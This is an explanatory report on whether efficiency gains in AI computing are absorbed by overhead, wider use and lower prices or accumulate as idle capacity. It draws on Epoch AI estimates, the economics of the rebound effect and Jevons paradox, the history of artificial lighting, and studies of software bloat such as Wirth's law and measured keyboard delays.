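# Whether efficiency gains in AI are absorbed by overhead or build up as unused capability

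## What efficiency gains, overhead and surplus mean

An *efficiency gain* is a fall in the computing power or money needed to get a fixed level of performance from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Both fall sharply every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost falls by a factor of 13 a year. By their estimate, an OpenAI model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

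Where the saving goes is less clear. People may use AI more. Developers may spend the saving on longer reasoning, more elaborate software and repeated checks for each request, or pass it on as lower prices. Some machines may also be left idle. The difference matters to forecasters because a developer could bring idle computing power into use all at once, but could not do the same with computing power already in productive use. If the idle reserve were large, a single software advance could raise AI capabilities far above their trend.

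The dispute is older than today's AI industry. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong, one participant asked whether there would be any reserve of unused resources, since developers would have put them to work while AI was still below human level. The participant suggested that a reserve might still exist if the ability to use the resources arrived suddenly, for instance because weaker systems could not read.

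### Where the savings come from

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers bill customers by the token. *Training* builds a model, and *inference* runs the finished model to answer requests. The model usually runs inside a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A coding agent, for example, is a model in a scaffold that lets it edit files, run tests and try again. All of this uses tokens, because the model has to read each test result and write each new attempt.

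Some of the yearly gain comes from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. The rise was uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Better training methods and data are another source of efficiency gains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked these gains by counting the arithmetic operations needed to train a classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times fewer operations, while hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so together they would make the 2012 result about 480 times cheaper. For more recent systems, *Mechanisms to Verify International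 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms alone improve efficiency about threefold a year.

The remaining source is more efficient inference. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, so the same chips produce more text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an inference gain lowers costs immediately, while a better training algorithm has no effect until the next training run. A developer can therefore free machines the day it installs an inference improvement, but a training improvement frees none until a new model replaces the old one.

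Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency gains, overhead and surplus. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but attributed only about a threefold fall to algorithms after excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, and suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. When a developer gives up that premium, customers pay less, but no chips are freed for other work.

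### The meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI forecasting usually call a reserve of this sort an "overhang", but Stein-Perlman (2023) reported in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that the term had no consensus definition. When he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods.

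The oldest sense is hardware that exists before the software to run on it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone works out how to write one. As soon as one such system exists, there are probably a great many. If the software comes before hardware is that plentiful, the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare. This report uses *hardware overhang* to mean existing hardware that someone could quickly use to run or train much more powerful AI.

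Under Stein-Perlman's preferred definition, there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training runs. This can be true even if no chips are idle. A company whose machines are all busy serving customers could use half of them to train a larger model instead. It would lose revenue by doing so, which makes this a different kind of reserve from a stock of unused chips.

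A finished model can also be copied many times. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) described human-level AIs copying themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumbered people. Li and Bye (2026) considered a milder version in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They estimated from projected memory chip shipments through 2027 that the resulting hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running continuously, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work for the agents or a glut of them.

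Unused capability can also include abilities that nobody has found yet. When GPT-4 came out, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote that it had a "capability overhang", meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do (quoted in Willison 2023). OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) later used the phrase for the gap between what the tools can do and how ordinary customers use them. The analyst Benedict Evans thought this was a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet clearly fit its market (quoted in Willison 2026).

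Clark's version is about ignorance and OpenAI's is about habit, but both fit a broad definition of *capability overhang*: abilities of existing models that users or developers have not drawn out. Its size is disputed. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies race to the next model before they understand the current one, while a commenter on it guessed that the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. The overhang can grow even when every chip is in use. Efficiency gains bear most directly on hardware.

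### An accounting identity

Call the computing power at work on inference C, and the number of tokens it produces per unit e. Let n be the number of tokens an average task uses, and T the number of tasks served in a given time. Then

C × e = n × T

The left side of the equation is the number of tokens the machines produce, which equals the number the tasks use, on the right. If C is all the installed computing power, the left side becomes the number of tokens the machines could produce, and any amount by which it exceeds the right side is idle capacity.

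Suppose every machine is busy at the start, C stays fixed, and engineers raise e tenfold. Over the same period, the average task comes to use four times as many tokens, and customers submit twice as many tasks. Consumption rises eightfold (4 × 2) and capacity tenfold, so 80% of capacity is in use and 20% is idle. If the number of tasks had risen 2.5 times instead, no capacity would be idle.

With a fixed budget, cheaper chips raise C, while faster serving raises e. Better training raises e only if the developer uses it to offer a smaller model of the same quality. Training a better model of the same size may leave e unchanged. A price cut uses more computing power only if it leads customers to ask for more (economists call the part of an expected saving lost this way the *rebound effect*). Otherwise, the developer needs fewer chips or some chips stand idle.

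Recent data let us roughly separate these quantities. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, which implies that e rose by a factor of about 1.8. On the other side of the equation, OpenAI found that its heavy users (the 95th percentile of Plus subscribers) consumed seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. So heavy users differ in both n and T, in that they give the model more problems and harder ones.

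These quantities affect one another, however. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could have produced at the end of 2025. Running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could have produced an estimated 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session. Epoch AI put the potential demand from software engineers who use AI daily at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The same chips could therefore be mostly idle or badly overloaded, depending on how long the requests are.

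### Wasted, useful and idle

In the worked example the fourfold rise in n is the awkward part. Nothing in the identity shows what the extra tokens bought.

The extra tokens may not have improved the result. The model may now write four pages of reasoning to reach an answer it used to reach in one, or the scaffold may run checks that never change the result. *Overhead* is computing power spent on a task beyond what the leanest known method would need for the same result. If the extra tokens add nothing, three quarters of the tokens used are overhead. Of ten units of capacity, two then do necessary work, six are overhead and two are idle.

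The longer reasoning may instead solve problems that the short version got wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training behind current reasoning models, improves models mainly by letting them make productive use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds this framing useful but stresses how fast the cost of any given capability falls. If Ord is right about the average task, eight of the ten units do useful work, none are wasted and two are idle.

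If the extra tokens are waste that developers can strip out, the same machines could handle five times as many tasks with no loss of quality, but only a quarter more if the tokens are useful. The data center's meters would give the same readings in both cases, even though the reserves would be very different. *Recoverable overhead* is the part of overhead that developers could remove quickly without losing quality. Some waste will not qualify, because nobody can tell in advance which checks are redundant.

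### What each hypothesis predicts

*Absorption* means that an efficiency gain is used for overhead, extra usage or lower prices, so no unused reserve builds up. The rival hypothesis is that gains arrive faster than people find uses for them.

| | If gains are absorbed | If a reserve builds up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle capacity | Small and not growing; usage limits and queues | A growing share of chips without work |
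| Tokens per task | Rise, unless more tasks take up the gain | Rise too slowly, even with more tasks, to fill capacity |
| Prices | A fixed result gets cheaper, but chip time stays expensive | Chip time itself gets cheap, as owners of idle machines undercut one another |
| Trend breaks | Rare, since each gain goes to work as it arrives | A steady trend, then a jump when someone releases the reserve |

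The price of a fixed result falls under both hypotheses, so the 13-fold decline does not distinguish between them. The price of capacity is more informative. Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while rough proxies for demand grew about tenfold, so it expected tokens from large models to become more expensive. It could not say how much of the growth in demand came from small, cheap models, which would make the shortage look worse than it is. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply in November 2026. This is evidence against a large pool of idle machines, though companies can also queue for chips they will not fully use.

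Detecting a break in the trend of AI capability requires a measure that stays comparable over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides one by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, fitted so that a model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A sudden jump in capability would show up as a departure from that trend.

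One departure has already happened on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which builds on the same method. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so tokens per task rose as progress sped up. The capability curve would look the same whether developers used spare computing capacity or bought new chips for the purpose. We would need to know how busy their machines were beforehand to tell which happened.

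Recoverable overhead makes the table even harder to interpret. A developer whose machines do a lot of unnecessary work would show little idle capacity, many tokens per task and expensive chip time, which are all signs of absorption. But the developer could still produce a jump by eliminating that work.

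## Economic theory: when cheaper use leads to more use

The absorption hypothesis goes back to a nineteenth-century argument about coal. In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons (1865) wrote that he expected better engines to exhaust Britain's mines sooner. Many people in Britain expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make up for a failing coal supply, but Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically means using less of it.

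Jevons calculated an industry's coal use much as one would calculate token use, multiplying the number of works by the average amount of coal each burned. He argued that if blast furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls, customers buy more, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Cheaper iron also helps other coal-burning industries grow. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed per ton to less than a third of its earlier level, while their total coal consumption had risen tenfold. Their output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold, though some of that growth would probably have happened without the better furnaces.

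Jevons's other main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it burned hardly any coal overall. Later engineers raised the work done per bushel of coal ten- to fifteenfold in less than a century, which made it worthwhile to use steam to drain deep mines and power factories. Jevons thought the steam plough would come next. It cost about as much to run as a team of horses, so even a modest fuel saving could bring it to farms across the country.

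Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought that if families went without a good fire, most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations.

### Measuring the rebound

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, expresses the rebound effect as a share of the expected saving:

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

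The potential saving is what people would save if they did not change their behavior. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model has a potential saving of 10 kilowatt-hours, but the owner runs it a little more and uses 1 of those 10, so the rebound is 10%. At 100% nothing is saved, and above 100% total energy use rises, which economists call *backfire*.

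The air conditioner is an example of *direct* rebound, in which people use more of the service that became cheaper. In *indirect* rebound, people spend the savings on something else, as when the owner of an efficient car spends the fuel savings on a flight. *Economy-wide* rebound includes both, along with effects on prices and growth. If American drivers burn less oil, for instance, the world price falls and people elsewhere burn more. Gillingham and colleagues put this price effect at 20–30% for oil. It would be larger if oil producers could not easily adjust their output, but it cannot cause backfire by itself.

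### What a tenfold gain does

The direct rebound depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, written ε: the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Suppose computing power is the only cost of a task, and engineers cut the amount each task needs by a factor of k. The price of a task falls by the same factor. If the elasticity is constant, customers order k^ε times as many tasks, each using 1/k as much computing power as before. Total use therefore changes by a factor of

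k^ε × 1/k = k^(ε−1)

For a tenfold gain (k = 10), this gives:

| Elasticity | Tasks | Computing power used | Rebound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of the old level | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as many | Twice the old level | 211% |

In the first row, customers save 68% of the computing power when they could have saved 90%, so the rebound is 24%. For very small efficiency gains, the rebound roughly equals the elasticity, which here is 50%. Rebound percentages from slightly better appliances therefore do not apply to tenfold gains.

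The formula also assumes that buyers can get as much computing power as they want at a constant price. In the short run, however, the number of chips is nearly fixed, so after a tenfold efficiency gain their owners must sell ten times as many tasks to keep them all busy. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of a task would have to fall to a hundredth of its old level, and the price of an hour of chip time would fall to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1, chip time would cost the same as before, and with 1.3 it would cost 70% more. If a tenth of the old price did not cover the electricity, some owners would switch machines off. A reserve of idle chips is therefore most likely when demand is inelastic (ε below 1).

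### The dispute over backfire

In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived Jevons's claim. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, named it the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and tested it against standard growth theory. The postulate holds that, at fixed energy prices, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without them, an outcome called backfire. Energy use that rises alongside efficiency does not prove the postulate, because it might have risen anyway. Saunders found that backfire is possible in growth theory under "fairly reasonable conditions", but did not claim to have proved the postulate.

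His results depend on how easily businesses can replace labor, machines and materials with energy. In the short-run version that Stern sets out, the rebound is

R = σ ÷ (1 − s)

where σ measures how easily energy replaces other inputs and s is energy's share of costs. If energy makes up a tenth of costs, backfire requires σ to be above 0.9. Stern cites research suggesting that σ could be between 0.6 and 1. At 0.7 the rebound is 78%, rising to about 83% in the long run as businesses invest more.

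Gillingham and colleagues object that models of this kind can produce almost any answer. If businesses must combine energy with other inputs in fixed proportions, σ is zero and so is the rebound. They think businesses mostly use energy alongside labor and machines and seldom as a replacement for them. In the studies they consider most reliable, which cover driving and household electricity, the direct rebound is usually 5–25%. In most cases, they put the total rebound for consumers at 20–40% and do not expect the economy-wide rebound to exceed 60%. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an OECD analysis of 76 studies, found an average direct rebound of 12% in the short run and 32% in the long run.

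These are mostly estimates for households and drivers, while Jevons was writing about industry. The economy-wide evidence is less favorable to the sceptics. Stern reports that simulations typically give a rebound of 50–100%, and that two more recent studies of the United States estimate it at around 100%, though he doubts that either isolated an efficiency gain. Some household evidence also contradicts the sceptics. Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González (2025), in *Worldwide Rebound Effects*, traced how households spend the money they save and found backfire in 56% of countries when all types of energy use become more efficient.

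The type of technology may explain part of the disagreement. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, found no good evidence that every cost-effective improvement backfires. They considered backfire more likely for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine than for home insulation, which has only one use. They thought it especially likely when producers use the general-purpose technology and the improvement comes early in its adoption. On these criteria, AI looks more like the steam engine.

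### Three centuries of artificial light

Artificial lighting has one of the longest records of prices and use. William Nordhaus showed in 1996 that the price of light had fallen much further than the price of fuel because lamps had improved. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) assembles British figures from 1711 onward and estimates the elasticity over successive fifty-year windows. The last column below is the price times the amount used, as a share of average income.

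| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (pounds, 2000 prices) | Lumen-hours used per person | Price elasticity in that decade | Share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,100 | 1.2 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13,000 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | 250 | 255,000 | 0.9 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100,000 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 13,000,000 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

A million lumen-hours is about as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives in 1,400 hours. Until about 1900 the elasticity was above 1, so more efficient lamps increased the energy used for lighting, other things being equal. It peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, when gas lighting was spreading through the middle classes and kerosene was bringing better light to poorer households. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that once light was good and cheap enough, people could work, study and socialize after dark, which made them want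 more light.

In the twentieth century the elasticity fell to between 0.4 and 0.8. Better lamps now saved energy, although extra use still cancelled about half the potential saving from a small improvement. People also responded less to rising incomes. A 10% rise in income went with about 33% more lighting in the 1890s, but only 3% more around 2000. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) describes a similar rise and fall in the response to income for British energy services generally. One would expect this fall if people eventually have most of the light they want.

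Fouquet and Pearson warn that the early data are weak and that their elasticities could be artefacts of the method. They discarded some of their mid-nineteenth-century income elasticities, which were implausibly negative. But a simpler check gives a similar result. If a 1% fall in price and a 1% rise in income had each increased lighting use by 1%, use per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually grew about 220-fold in the nineteenth century and 50-fold in the twentieth.

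Another study, which Stern cites, found that spending on lighting stayed at a constant share of GDP for three centuries, implying a rebound near 100% throughout. But the British shares in the table rise and then fall tenfold, so a constant elasticity fits them badly. Unmet demand still seems to matter. Fouquet and Pearson cite estimates of 5–20% for the rebound in household lighting generally, but 50–200% for poor rural households in India in the 1990s.

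### Why AI may differ

The buyer of an AI service can redesign a task to use far more computing power, whereas a room needs only so much light. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what organizations might do if automated evaluation became very cheap. A company that checks a tenth of its transactions could check them all. It could also judge a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three, examine unfinished work as well as final results, or have one evaluator check another. Hill presents this as a hypothesis to test, not as something that has happened.

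Using more tokens per task reduces the saving in computing power, but it also keeps the price of a task from falling as far. Suppose tokens become ten times cheaper, the elasticity of demand for tasks is 0.5, and buyers quadruple the tokens they use per task. Each task is then 2.5 times cheaper, and buyers order 1.6 times as many. Total use of computing power falls to 63% of its old level, compared with 32% if tokens per task had not changed. Unless better results attracted extra buyers, it would return to its old level only if tokens per task rose tenfold.

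Cheaper use also opens new applications, as Jevons expected for the steam plough. An AI system that costs slightly more than the worker it would assist or replace may have few buyers, and a small price cut could bring in many. The sceptics' view of energy may not apply to AI here. If computing power can take over paid work, it replaces other inputs more easily than energy does, which means a larger rebound in Saunders's model.

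Hill lists several conditions under which demand would fail to take off. There may be little unmet demand, extra evaluations may be worth little, or the human work of preparing evidence, setting criteria and handling exceptions may cost more than the AI itself. Suppose computing power accounts for half the cost of a task and human work for the other half. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing then cuts the total by only 45%. With an elasticity of 1.3, customers order 2.2 times as many tasks, and the computing power used falls to 22% of its old level, whereas it would double if computing were the only cost.

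Backfire is therefore most likely when demand is elastic, the resource makes up most of the cost, many uses are only slightly too expensive, and suppliers can expand. If suppliers cannot expand, the extra demand raises the price of chip time instead.

Total use can also rise without backfire. In *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, Magee and Devezas (2016) add growth in population and income to the elasticity formula. If efficiency improves 10% a year and the elasticity is 0.5, efficiency gains alone would cut resource use by about 5% a year, but growth in the number and wealth of customers can more than offset that. Magee and Devezas examined 57 materials and technologies, including information technology, and found no case in which total use was falling.

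Suppliers add to the growth by reinvesting what they earn. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (Sharma, 2024) reports that the energy use of Google's data centers rose 3.7 times from 2016 to 2022 despite efficiency gains. Sharma argues that efficiency raises revenue, which companies spend on more data centers. He finds that energy use at Google and Meta rose in proportion to each company's cumulative revenue. But both would rise together in almost any growing company, so the correlation is weak evidence that efficiency caused the growth.

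The elasticity of demand for AI is hard to measure because new models usually change in quality as well as price. Gillingham and colleagues describe the same problem with appliances. When a program in Mexico helped households replace old appliances, electricity use fell only 7% in homes that replaced refrigerators and rose in homes that replaced air conditioners. The new machines may have been larger or quieter, so the results do not isolate the effect of efficiency. Similarly, if customers use far more tokens after a cheaper and more capable model comes out, some of the increase is a response to its new capabilities.

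### Extra use and extra value

A rebound of 100% means an efficiency gain has freed no resources overall, but the extra use may still be valuable. If a developer's computing use is unchanged after a tenfold gain, the developer may be completing ten times as many tasks, or using ten times as many tokens to get the same answers. The extra use is overhead only in the second case.

Gillingham and colleagues regard rebound as mostly a benefit, because people value the extra driving or home cooling. The same reasoning suggests that most extra AI use is worth at least what buyers pay for it. But when the price falls by 90%, uses worth only a tenth as much become worth buying. A developer that needed machines for a large training run could drop these uses first and lose little revenue. Computing power can therefore be fully absorbed by useful work and still be fairly easy to redirect.

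Buyers can also misjudge what they are getting. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models judged the same work. Their errors overlapped so much that a company running all nine would have paid for nine evaluations but received about as much information as two independent judges would provide.

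## The historical record: where faster computers' power went

From the mid-1970s until 2004, the speed of a single computer processor rose 40–50% a year. An unchanged program could run five to eight times faster on a machine bought five years later. Programmers have long argued about what became of the extra power. The best-known answer is Wirth's law, which is that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up. Another version is "Grove giveth and Gates taketh away", after the heads of Intel and Microsoft. A third is that software efficiency halves every 18 months, which would cancel a doubling of hardware speed over the same period.

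### Wirth's complaint

The law is named after Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the programming language Pascal. He stated it in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) but credited it to Martin Reiser. He offered it partly as a joke and thought such general laws could be neither proved nor refuted.

Wirth's examples were basic tools. Around 1970, a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory, and a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, had to fit in 32 kilobytes. By 1995, editors took about 100 times as much memory and compilers took megabytes, though Wirth thought they still did essentially the same jobs. Intel's main line of processors became 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993, and he believed modern software would be unusable without gains of that kind.

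Wirth put most of the blame on time pressure. The first product on the market usually beats a better one that arrives later, so programmers patch a clumsy design instead of simplifying it. Vendors also add almost any feature that users request and sell everything as one package, so each customer's machine carries features that only other customers wanted. Customers put up with this because hardware keeps improving and they have trouble telling essential features from optional ones.

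As a counterexample, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht wrote an operating system called Oberon from scratch in three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took less than 200 kilobytes. Oberon loads other parts only when the user needs them and never keeps two copies of the same part in memory. Some of the saving came from limiting the basic system to text, without icons or pictures. Oberon therefore shows that a useful system can be small, but not that Microsoft could have shrunk Windows to that size and kept its customers. The saving also took careful design, which Wirth said rarely succeeds without several attempts.

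Programmers still make the same complaint. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software* describes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that depend on 1,600 pieces of outside code. Its main concern is security, because more code gives attackers more places to find a flaw.

### How Microsoft spent the gain

*Spending Moore's Dividend* (2008), a Microsoft Research report by James Larus, is the fullest attempt to trace where the power of faster computers went. The title refers to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In a revised version (2009), Larus calculates that an Intel processor from 2006 scored 375 times higher on a standard speed test than one from 1995.

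Larus began with a claim by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, that "software is a gas" and expands to fill any computer. Windows fit this claim by some measures but not others. Its lines of code quadrupled between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, but their growth then fell far behind Moore's law, because a company can't keep multiplying its output of code without multiplying its programmers. The processor speed and memory that Microsoft recommended for each version kept pace with Moore's law, and the recommended disk space grew even faster.

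The recommendations are an imperfect measure of what Windows needed. Larus points out that Microsoft's developers wanted to raise them, while its marketing staff wanted to keep them low so that more people could buy the product. They may have followed Moore's law partly because customers' computers did. Still, hardware requirements grew much faster than the code, so longer programs can't account for all of the spending. Larus looked for the rest in several places:

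| Use of the extra power | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Features | A full-page image sent to a printer grew from 1 to 96 megabytes |
| Security | Checks for invalid memory access slowed an experimental operating system by about 4.5% |
| Safer languages | A program that only displays "Hello World" used about five times as much memory in C# as in the older language C |
| Layers of abstraction | Converting one date between formats in an IBM business application took 268 calls to other pieces of code |
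| Programmers' time | Code that runs acceptably may use twice the resources it would need after tuning |

These figures come from different programs, so they can't be added together to show where all the power went. Larus called his explanations hypotheses and said that nobody had systematically measured how software's use of resources changed.

Oliver Foehr, a Microsoft developer, examined why the Windows print spooler, which prepares documents for the printer, did not run 50 times faster in 2008 than in Windows 95. He estimated that new functions such as security and notifications slowed it by a factor of 1.5 to 4 and that more elaborate printer drivers slowed it by another factor of 2, for a combined factor of 3 to 8. Printers also went from 300 to 600 dots per inch in each direction and from 1 to 24 bits of color per dot, which multiplied the data by 96. If the work grew in proportion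 to the data, sharper color printing alone could have used up the whole 50-fold gain. That extra work is useful for color printing but might be considered waste when printing a plain letter.

The "Hello World" experiments also suggest that visible features can add more computation than a convenient programming language does. Showing the words in a pop-up window took 21 to 31 times as much computation as printing them as plain text. Switching from C++ to C#, which protects programmers from more kinds of error, multiplied the computation by only 1.5 to 2.2.

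Larus describes a cycle in which software kept using up gains in processor speed. Faster processors let vendors add features, which required larger teams of programmers. Larger teams needed languages and libraries that hid the details of the machine, and these made programs slower, which created demand for faster processors.

Some of the gain went unused because the time needed to fetch data from memory improved only about 7% a year, so processors increasingly waited for data. Larus thought such bottlenecks largely explained why people felt their computers were already "fast enough". A faster processor helps little when the delay is elsewhere, and other work that also had to wait for memory could make little use of the idle cycles.

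### Keyboard delays since 1977

Wirth's law is about speed, and memory use is only indirect evidence of it. A more direct test comes from the programmer Dan Luu, in *Input Lag* (2017), who filmed computers with a high-speed camera to measure the delay between pressing a key and seeing the character. He started timing when the key began to move and stopped when the screen had finished changing. His cameras could resolve about 4 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond for the fastest machines, and he rounded the results to the nearest 10. Some of Luu's results were:

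| Computer | Year | Delay (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 60 |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 300 |
| Macintosh Color Classic | 1993 | 90 |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS 9 | 2002 | 70 |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS X | 2002 | 120 |
| Custom PC with a 165 Hz display | 2014 | 50 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Linux | 2017 | 170 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 200 |

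The 2017 Windows machine had about 500,000 times as many transistors in its processor as the Apple IIe, yet it took almost seven times as long to show a letter, slightly longer than a packet of data would take to travel around the world.

But the trend is uneven. The slowest computer in the test dates from 1986. Luu also measured whichever machines he came across, using their default settings and terminal program, and the choice of terminal alone can change the result by 20 to 30 milliseconds. Comparisons on the same machine are more reliable. On the iMac, the newer operating system added 50 milliseconds. On the PowerSpec, a cheap video card that redrew the screen 60 times a second instead of 30 cut the delay under Linux from 170 to 90 milliseconds.

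The video card example also shows why these delays are poor evidence about where computing power went. The computer spends much of the delay waiting to scan the keyboard, pass the event from one program to another or redraw the screen. Luu quotes a former Apple engineer's estimate that the work between a touch and the response on an iPhone usually takes only a few milliseconds of processor time. So although users did not get faster responses from faster processors, the processors weren't necessarily busy, and a slow response can mean either overhead or idle capacity.

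### Waste or exchange

Wirth noted the computing resources that windows, menus and icons used but gave little weight to their benefits. They let millions of people use a computer without learning typed commands, a large benefit even if a text editor still only inserts and deletes text. Luu thinks that much of the complexity behind slow responses is also useful. For instance, a modern operating system can run many programs at once, and the handoffs between them cause part of the delay. Engineers could remove much of this complexity by rewriting everything together, but hardly anyone would find that worth the effort.

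Features that look useless to one person may be useful overall. According to Larus, Microsoft reportedly studied how people used Office and found that a given person might use only 10% of the features, while customers as a whole used all of them. The other 90% was overhead for that person, but Microsoft could not remove any of it without annoying someone.

People also used faster computers to save programmers' time. Lutz Prechelt's *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000) measured this tradeoff with 80 programs that all turned telephone numbers into words from a dictionary. Programs in scripting languages such as Python and Perl took a median of 3.1 hours to write, compared with 10 hours in C, C++ and Java. Compared with C and C++ programs, the scripts probably took at least 1.3 times as long to run and used at least 85% more memory.

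The two groups of programmers were not strictly comparable, because students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs in a controlled experiment, while volunteers from the internet wrote the scripts and reported their own hours. After checking the hours against the length of the programs, Prechelt concluded that scripts save about half the work. That saving often justifies a slower program. If a script saves five hours of work and each run takes ten seconds longer, it has to run 1,800 times before the extra running time adds up to five hours, and an hour of a computer's time is much cheaper than an hour of a programmer's.

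But some of the power did go to waste. Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, tested seven years of releases of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on a single server. Three quarters of the basic operations they measured had become slower. They traced the major slowdowns to 11 changes: security measures, new features and configuration changes, some of which were mistakes. They removed most of the slowdown caused by two of the security measures without weakening the protection. Turning off all 11 changes made a test of the database Redis run up to 56% faster, but only part of that speed-up was possible without losing protection or features.

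So Wirth was right that software can use up hardware gains, but wrong to treat nearly all of that use as waste. Neither Larus nor anyone he cites could work out how much of it was useful.

### Where users kept paying for speed

In other fields, a faster computer gives a better result. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that differences in computing power explained 49–94% of the differences in performance. Users in these fields spent so much on computing that their computing power grew faster than hardware improved.

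A tenfold increase in computing power went with three-day forecasts that were about a third of a degree more accurate, and with a gain of 242 points in a chess program's Elo rating, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. These are correlations, and programmers were also improving their methods over the same decades, so some of the gains may be due to better algorithms. But the pattern explains why forecasters never ran out of uses for faster machines, since each further modest improvement took another tenfold increase in computing power.

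In some fields, better software multiplied the gains from faster hardware. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that find the best solution to planning problems such as scheduling. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Better algorithms added a factor of 9 for the simpler class of problems and about 50 for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, which brought the total speed-ups to about 180-fold and 1,000-fold, though these varied greatly from one problem to another. Under Wirth's law, the programs would have become slower overall.

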